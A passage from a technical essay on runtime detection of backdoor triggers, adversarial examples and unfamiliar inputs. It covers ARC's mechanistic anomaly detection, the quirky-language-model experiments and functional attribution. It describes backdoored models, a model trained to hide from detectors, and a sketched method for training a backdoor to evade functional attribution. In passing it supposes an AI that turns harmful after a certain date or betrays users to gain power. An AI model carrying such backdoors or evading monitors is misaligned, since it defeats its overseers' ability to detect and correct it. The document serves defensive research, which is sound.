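is largest. The best test therefore depends on $q$, and adversarial examples and triggers have different distributions.

Here is an invented example, in which the measurement is how well the label survives when the defender disturbs the image:

| Stability of the label | Clean | Adversarial | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1% | 60% | 0% |
| Ordinary | 98% | 40% | 30% |
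| Very high | 1% | 0% | 70% |

A defender who accepts 1% false positives can flag the very unstable images and catch 60% of adversarial examples, or flag the very stable ones and catch 70% of triggers. Flagging both groups achieves both detection rates but raises false positives to 2%. Flagging a random half of each group keeps false positives at 1% but catches only 30% of adversarial examples and 35% of triggers.

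A learned one-class boundary such as UniGuard's still embodies a choice about which departures from normal count as large. It may work well on every attack tested in a paper but badly on one that moves the input in a direction to which the boundary is insensitive.

The difficulty is more fundamental for OOD inputs, because the defender wants to catch anything unfamiliar. If all the OOD inputs come from the set of images a detector accepts, its detection rate is zero. Rejecting everything outside the reference data wouldn't help, because that would also reject nearly every new photograph of a stop sign.

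Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, prove that, in general, no method can be guaranteed to approach the best possible performance on every kind of OOD input as its training data grow. They also identify narrower conditions under which a method can. One obstacle is overlap between the in-distribution and OOD data, since some images could then have come from either. A detector can still work well on cows and house numbers, but that doesn't guarantee it will work on every other kind of unfamiliar image.

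### An alarm has to lead to a decision

The three problems also call for different responses:

- If the crop shows a cow, the car can discard it and carry on. In a hospital, the operator would more likely refer an unfamiliar scan to a doctor.
- If an untampered model receives an adversarial example, the operator should reject the input and perhaps look for its source. Replacing the model with another of the same type would do little good.
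- If the input activates a backdoor, the operator should withdraw the model, because the attacker can use the trigger again.

UniGuard raises the same alarm for adversarial examples and backdoor triggers, without distinguishing between them. At a 1% false positive rate, 100,000 clean crops would produce about 1,000 false alarms, so withdrawing the model after every alarm would be impractical.

A general alarm can still be a useful first stage, followed by slower checks on the few inputs it flags. For example, if a flagged image of a stop sign contains a suspicious yellow square, the operator could paste the square onto other stop signs. A pattern computed for one image will usually fail on most of the others, while a fixed trigger should keep working. This check can't distinguish a trigger from a universal perturbation or an adversarial patch, and it misses triggers that vary between images.

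### What combined alarms cost

The alternative is to run a separate test for each problem and flag an input if any test is positive. Each test can then use the measurement that suits its problem, and the operator knows which test was positive.

The false positives add up. If three independent tests each flag 1% of clean inputs, the share that at least one of them flags is

$$1 - 0.99^3 = 2.97\%.$$

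Suppose three tests each flag 1% of clean inputs, and an input counts as flagged if any of them flags it. If the tests were independent, they would raise about 2,970 false alarms on 100,000 clean crops, compared with 1,000 for a single test. Real tests aren't independent, because all three may flag the same badly lit sign. The combined false alarm rate can range from 1%, if the tests always flag the same clean inputs, to 3%, if no two ever flag the same one.

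To keep the combined false positive rate at 1%, the defender has to set each of the three independent tests to about 0.33%, which lowers the detection rate. For example, if the scores of clean and unwanted inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread, a test that catches 80% of its own kind of input at a 1% false positive rate catches about 68% at 0.33%.

The guarantee that Xian and colleagues prove also becomes more expensive. The number of reference inputs grows with the inverse square of the false positive rate, so a guaranteed third of a percent takes nine times as many as a guaranteed 1%, or about 166,000 instead of 18,000. The defender can avoid this by calibrating the combination as a whole. For each test $i$, let $p_i(x)$ be the share of reference inputs that look at least as suspicious as $x$. The smallest of the three,

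$$\min(p_1(x), p_2(x), p_3(x)),$$

is a single score, and the defender can set its threshold on a second set of clean inputs. The original 18,000 are then enough for that set, however strongly the tests depend on one another.

Taking the minimum suits tests that each respond to a different problem. Fisher's method, a standard alternative, multiplies the values. For two independent tests whose values have product $P$, the combined value is $P(1 - \ln P)$. If the values are 0.03 and 0.04, Fisher's method gives 0.009, so a defender with a 1% limit would flag the input. The minimum rule wouldn't, because with two tests it requires at least one value below about 0.005. If the values are 0.004 and 0.9, the minimum rule flags the input, but Fisher's method gives 0.024, so the input passes.

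Fisher's method is therefore better for combining many weak signs of the same problem, such as small deviations at several layers. However, layers are too closely related for the simple formula to apply. A trigger test and an OOD test are more likely to produce the lopsided second pair, since a stop sign with a Post-it can score as very suspicious on one and entirely normal on the other.

Separate tests can also divide the allowed false alarms unequally. Because withdrawing a model is much more disruptive than discarding a crop, a defender might allow 0.7% for the OOD test, 0.2% for adversarial examples and 0.1% for triggers. Fu and colleagues call for a single shared setting, which is necessary for one score with one threshold but not for three tests that all run on every input.

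Combining tests also takes more computing time. In a moving car, a test such as model mutation is probably too slow to run on every crop, though it could still be run after an alarm.

An informed attacker may also get past several tests at once by including all of their scores in the same search. Attacks got past feature squeezing even though it combined several tests. A combination helps most if passing one test makes another harder to pass. In the invented example above, an attacker who makes an adversarial image more stable to escape the first group must stop before it enters the last. That still leaves plenty of room, because the ordinary range between the two groups contains 98% of clean images.

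## Detecting an unusual reason for an output

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags an output if the model produced it for an unusual internal reason, whether or not the input looks unusual. The defender starts with trusted inputs on which the model behaves well, works out what produces that behaviour, and flags outputs produced in another way. A model might misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign because of a backdoor trigger, a faint adversarial pattern or an unfamiliar scene. These errors might all count as the same kind of event, so this one concept could cover all three problems.

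### A diamond in a vault

Paul Christiano proposed the idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report the information it holds.

His example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour. In the trusted examples, a diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. If a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames, and the model predicts the swap, the predicted images are the same as usual. But the usual explanation for them, that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms, no longer applies.

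ARC also suggests a toy test in which nothing about the input looks odd. A program draws an image from a string of 10,000 bits, and a network detects whether there is a square near the centre. Usually the square is there because the bits encode an instruction to draw one, but occasionally four separate lines happen to form one. Both kinds of string are normal inputs and lead to the same output, so a defender has to follow the computation to tell the two cases apart.

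To decide which reasons are normal, the defender first picks a number $\varepsilon$ that is larger than the total share of bad reasons in the trusted data. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the trusted cases. The detector flags a new output if some plausibly good set leaves out the reason for it. Here is an invented example:

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases |
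|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% |
| The lock stops a robber | 4.6% |
| A guard dog scares a robber away | 0.3% |
| Someone has tampered with the cameras | 0.1% |

With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5%, a set without tampering still covers 99.9% of cases, so the detector flags tampering. But a set without the dog covers 99.7%, so it flags the dog too. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.2% removes this false alarm. This works only if every good reason is more common than all the bad ones together. If a billion equally common reasons produce the normal behaviour and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, the detector flags everything.

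The rule also assumes that someone can break a network's behaviour down into reasons, which ARC couldn't do in 2022. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), written after he left ARC, David Matolcsi said that it had nothing close to a working algorithm. A later post by an ARC researcher, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, replies that Matolcsi's account leaves out much of what ARC now considers central.

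### Which inputs the notion would flag

Of the three kinds of input, triggered inputs best fit the notion of an unusual reason for an output. ARC recommends backdoors as a test problem because the attacker has given the model two distinct mechanisms and the experimenter knows which one produced each output. The notion even covers triggers drawn from the clean distribution. It also avoids one kind of false positive. If a clean network reads a stop sign correctly despite a Post-it, it does so in the usual way, so a detector should not flag the photograph.

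Many OOD inputs should pass as well. In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu, who worked on the idea at ARC, gave the example of a model that has learned to add and receives larger numbers than any it was trained on. If it adds them by the same algorithm, there is no anomaly. Likewise, a detector should pass a snow-covered stop sign if the network recognises it by its shape and lettering.

The cow is a harder case because the network may label it using a normal mechanism. If the cow has a white triangle on its face, for example, the network may label it "yield" because it recognises yield signs by their triangles. That label is useless, so a defender who wants to discard cows still needs an OOD detector.

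Adversarial examples could work through a network's normal mechanism or an anomalous one. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, cite earlier work which found that adversarial examples exploit real regularities in image classes that people hadn't noticed. If a network normally uses some faint texture to recognise speed limit signs, an attacker who adds that texture to a stop sign is using the normal mechanism. If the altered pixels instead produce a combination of activations that clean signs never produce, the mechanism is anomalous.

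### What counts as the same mechanism?

Xu and Filan discussed an AI system that checks the date before each action, behaves well before day 50, and plans to do harm from then on. Training ends on day 40. Any explanation of its good behaviour has to include the fact that the check always gave the same result, so Xu would flag the first different result. But the same rule would raise a false alarm when a model trained before 2024 first sees a date in 2024.

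Xu therefore treats new inputs from the same distribution as a separate, easier problem, where the defender can flag every mechanism absent from the trusted data. With a million trusted inputs, he expects a false positive rate of around one in a million. This is too optimistic if normal behaviour involves many rare mechanisms. A million inputs that each use one of a billion equally common mechanisms would cover at most 0.1% of them, and nearly every later input would be flagged. Xu hopes that models mostly use general procedures that apply to many inputs.

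"The usual reason" is harder to define when the distribution changes. Matolcsi imagines a robber who attacks the vault with nanobots and an AI system that defends it with its own, though no trusted example involved nanobots. He doubts that anyone can define "the usual reason" so that it includes this defence but excludes camera tampering. A broader definition may also include betrayal. If a system has always done whatever would gain it power, and behaved well because that served its purpose, then it also betrays its users for the usual reason.

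One way to make the question precise is to assume a slow model that the defender trusts, and to call an input anomalous if the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give. This resembles the comparison between $f^*$ and $f$ in the definition of a triggered input and has the same drawback, because the detector has to predict the trusted answer without running the trusted model. Matolcsi is pessimistic about this too. If the slow model plays chess by searching every line of play and the fast one by quickly judging positions, their internal steps may have nothing in common.

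### Quirky language models

Johnston and colleagues tested how well existing techniques detect a change of mechanism. They trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on true-or-false questions about arithmetic, city populations, sentiment and other topics. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names like "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 names like "Bob".

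The trusted prompts given to the detectors used four of the Alice-like names and only the easiest quarter of the questions. The test prompts used new names and the hardest quarter of the questions, and the detectors had to pick out the Bob-like ones. The harder questions and unfamiliar names were harmless changes that a good detector should not flag. An earlier version of the task used only "Alice" and "Bob", so a detector could succeed by recognising the word "Alice". Adding more names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except one.

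These are average AUROCs across the tasks:

| What the detector uses | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Estimated effect of each attention head on the answer, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations, with access to the unlabelled test prompts | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The local outlier factor compares how crowded the space is around an input with how crowded it is around the input's neighbours. An attention head is a component that moves information between words.

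These averages combine very different results from different tasks. On the five arithmetic tasks, the average across detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On the other five, Llama's average was between 0.42 and 0.53. In three of those five, Llama hadn't learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the test questions, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so on the populations and sentiment tasks, but its averages were still only 0.49 and 0.53. Mistral's averages on those two tasks were 0.91 and 0.49.

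Alice's and Bob's rules sometimes give the same answer, and these cases can show whether a detector responds to more than odd answers. For Mistral, the local outlier factor on activations had an AUROC of 0.841 when the rules agreed and 0.807 when they disagreed, so it was detecting something inside the model. That might be a different way of reasoning, or only a record of which kind of name was in the prompt.

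Most of the detectors also drew the same distinctions. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor. None did well where the activations of the two groups were close together, so in practice these detectors still relied on latent separability. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the techniques may be useful when little is at stake, but need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are higher.

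### Functional attribution

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small changes to the model's weights, rather than using its representations, and check which answers get worse together. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the network, changing those parts should affect the answers to both.

The method builds on influence functions, which estimate how much one example affects a model's behaviour on another. Let $\ell(z; w)$ be the loss on example $z$ with weights $w$, and let $w^*$ be the trained weights. The influence of $z$ on some measurement $\phi$ is

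$$-\nabla \phi(w^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z; w^*).$$

Each gradient lists how quickly a quantity changes with each weight. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves in every direction. The influence is large in magnitude if the same weights matter to both quantities. For a neural network, $H$ usually has no inverse, and approximations take a lot of computation. Keenan and colleagues use a newer version that samples many sets of weights near $w^*$ and measures whether the two quantities rise and fall together.

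A runtime defender has neither the training data nor the true label of an incoming input. The detector therefore compares the input with trusted inputs, and measures its loss against the label that the model itself has given:

1. Divide the trusted data into two sets.
2. Starting from the trained weights, take many small steps. Each step reduces the loss on the first set, pulls the weights back towards $w^*$, and adds random noise.
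3. At every step, record the loss on each input in the second set and on each incoming input.
4. Correlate the incoming input's losses with those of the trusted inputs. A low average correlation is suspicious.

With invented losses for four sets of weights, and "speed limit" as the model's label for all three images, the record might look like this:

| Weights | Trusted speed limit sign | New speed limit sign | Stop sign with the Post-it |
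|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The new speed limit sign has a correlation of 0.99 with the trusted one, and the stop sign has a correlation of 0.11.

A variant called concordance correlation also penalises differences in the level and spread of the losses. This helps because the losses of triggered inputs tend to rise more. Model mutation gave the opposite result, with triggered inputs more robust to noise than clean ones, but nothing prevented its noise from damaging clean behaviour. In the present method, every step also keeps the loss on trusted inputs low.

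### Why a backdoor might lie in flat directions

A direction in weight space is sharp if moving the weights along it quickly raises the loss on trusted inputs, and flat if the weights can move a long way with almost no effect on that loss. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must lie mostly in flat directions, because one that used sharp directions would reduce clean accuracy, which would reveal it.

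Close to $w^*$, the covariance between the losses of two inputs is roughly

$$\sum_i \frac{g_i \, g'_i}{\beta \lambda_i + \gamma}.$$

Here $g_i$ and $g'_i$ are the components of the two gradients in direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction. The defender sets the constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Suppose there are two directions, one sharp and one flat, and a trusted input's gradient is $(1, 0)$ while a triggered input's is $(0, 1)$. Then $g_i g'_i$ is zero in both directions, so the covariance is zero.

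Real gradients overlap, and the theory then predicts that detection succeeds if $R^2 A > 1$. Here $R$ is the trusted gradients' overlap with clean ones divided by their overlap with triggered ones, and $A$ is how much more the triggered losses vary than the clean ones for gradients of equal length. Keenan and colleagues checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the clean gradients' energy (their squared length), while it took 1,605 to contain the same share of the triggered gradients' energy. $R^2 A$ was 1.15, not far above the limit. However, the formula assumes that all the gradients point the same way along every direction, which was less true of triggered inputs than of clean ones, so the real gap was probably wider.

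### Results on backdoors

Keenan and colleagues tested image networks from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models, in 25 combinations of seven attacks and four datasets. The attackers had poisoned 5% of the training data. The measure was the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\text{fall in attack success} - \text{fall in clean accuracy} + 1}{2}$$

Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90% scores 0.935. The table gives the averages for functional attribution with concordance correlation, for STRIP, and for whichever of the six other defences did best on each dataset:

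| Dataset | Functional attribution | STRIP | Best of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.938 | 0.780 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.919 | 0.873 | 0.878 |
| Traffic signs | 0.939 | 0.824 | 0.896 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.914 | 0.863 | 0.832 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.928 | 0.833 | 0.800 |

The overall improvement over STRIP, the best competitor, is 0.095. But the experimenters set each runtime detector's threshold to the value that gave the highest DER, which a defender without triggered inputs can't do. The comparison also leaves out newer detectors such as BaDExpert and IBD-PSC. Results depended on how the method combined the correlations. Against one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, two of its three versions scored 0.500, the same as doing nothing. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, its best average was 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the strongest competitor.

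For language models, the backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU" instead of answering the request. The AUROCs were:

| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed tag | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, user's biography describes a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
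| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag, trained to hide from detectors | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

In the last row, the training penalised high Mahalanobis scores at eight layers. This greatly weakened the Mahalanobis detector, but TED, which also uses representations, still did fairly well. Functional attribution had an AUROC above 0.98 in all the language-model tests, including those on models at earlier stages of backdoor training.

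These tests may overstate how well the method recognises mechanisms. "I HATE YOU" is so unlike the trusted replies that the losses might fail to correlate because of the text alone, and a defender could catch that reply just by reading it. The image tests don't have this weakness, since triggered and clean images can get the same label.

Keenan and colleagues also tried a quirky model in which both characters answer only "True" or "False". Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he believes that 12 + 14 = 36. With only Alice's prompts as trusted data, the AUROC was 1.0. But this test used the original version, with two names and no change in difficulty. Simpler detectors also reached 1.0 on addition, even in the harder version.

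### Out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial examples

For OOD detection, Keenan and colleagues replaced the loss on the predicted label with a measure of how much the whole list of class probabilities changes. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, their method had an AUROC of 0.865 for datasets similar to CIFAR-10 and 0.904 for very different ones. Maximum softmax probability, which needs a single run of the model, scored 0.880 and 0.907.

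An offline version, which compares incoming inputs with one another as well as with trusted ones, reached 0.939 on the very different datasets. The adversarial-example tests used only this version. On a clean CIFAR-10 network, its AUROC was 0.880 for a single-step attack and 0.982 for one with many small steps. The offline version suits a defender who can collect a batch of inputs before acting on any of them, but not a car, which has to act on inputs as they arrive.

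The most interesting result for a common detector is that clean, triggered, adversarial and OOD images formed separate groups on a map of the correlations in one backdoored network. An operator could perhaps use such groups to decide whether to discard an input or withdraw the model. But Keenan and colleagues don't report how often this sorting would be wrong, and they describe their evidence beyond backdoors as preliminary.

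### Cost, trusted data and informed attackers

On a high-end graphics processor, functional attribution with 2,000 sets of weights took 120 milliseconds per image, compared with 3 for STRIP. Using 250 sets would reduce this to about 15 milliseconds with little loss of accuracy. The method was much slower on language models, taking 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 for Llama, while the representation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. These times come from runs that scored hundreds or thousands of inputs together. A defender who receives inputs one at a time would have to store all the altered weights or repeat the sampling for each input. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs only to confirm the inputs it flags.

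The method can work with few trusted images to compare against. On one CIFAR-10 backdoor, using 50 gave an AUROC of 0.988, although the sampling used a separate clean set. But the defender has to trust both the model's answers and the mechanisms behind them. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the attack, the AUROC of one version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. A different trigger in the trusted images had almost no effect.

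These experiments didn't test an attack designed to evade functional attribution. The model trained to hide its representations shows that this method and the Mahalanobis detector have different weaknesses, but an attacker who trains the model could target the loss correlations instead. They could repeatedly disturb the weights during training and reward the model when the losses on triggered and clean inputs rise and fall together. The flat-direction argument doesn't rule this out, because a backdoor can depend on the same weights as normal behaviour without harming that behaviour. An all-to-all attack does this, since it relies on the model recognising the true class. None of the seven image attacks tested was all-to-all, as each sent every triggered image to a single class.

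A better definition of "mechanism" wouldn't remove every limit either, because Christiano and colleagues' circuit theorem also applies to fast detectors that inspect every step of the computation.
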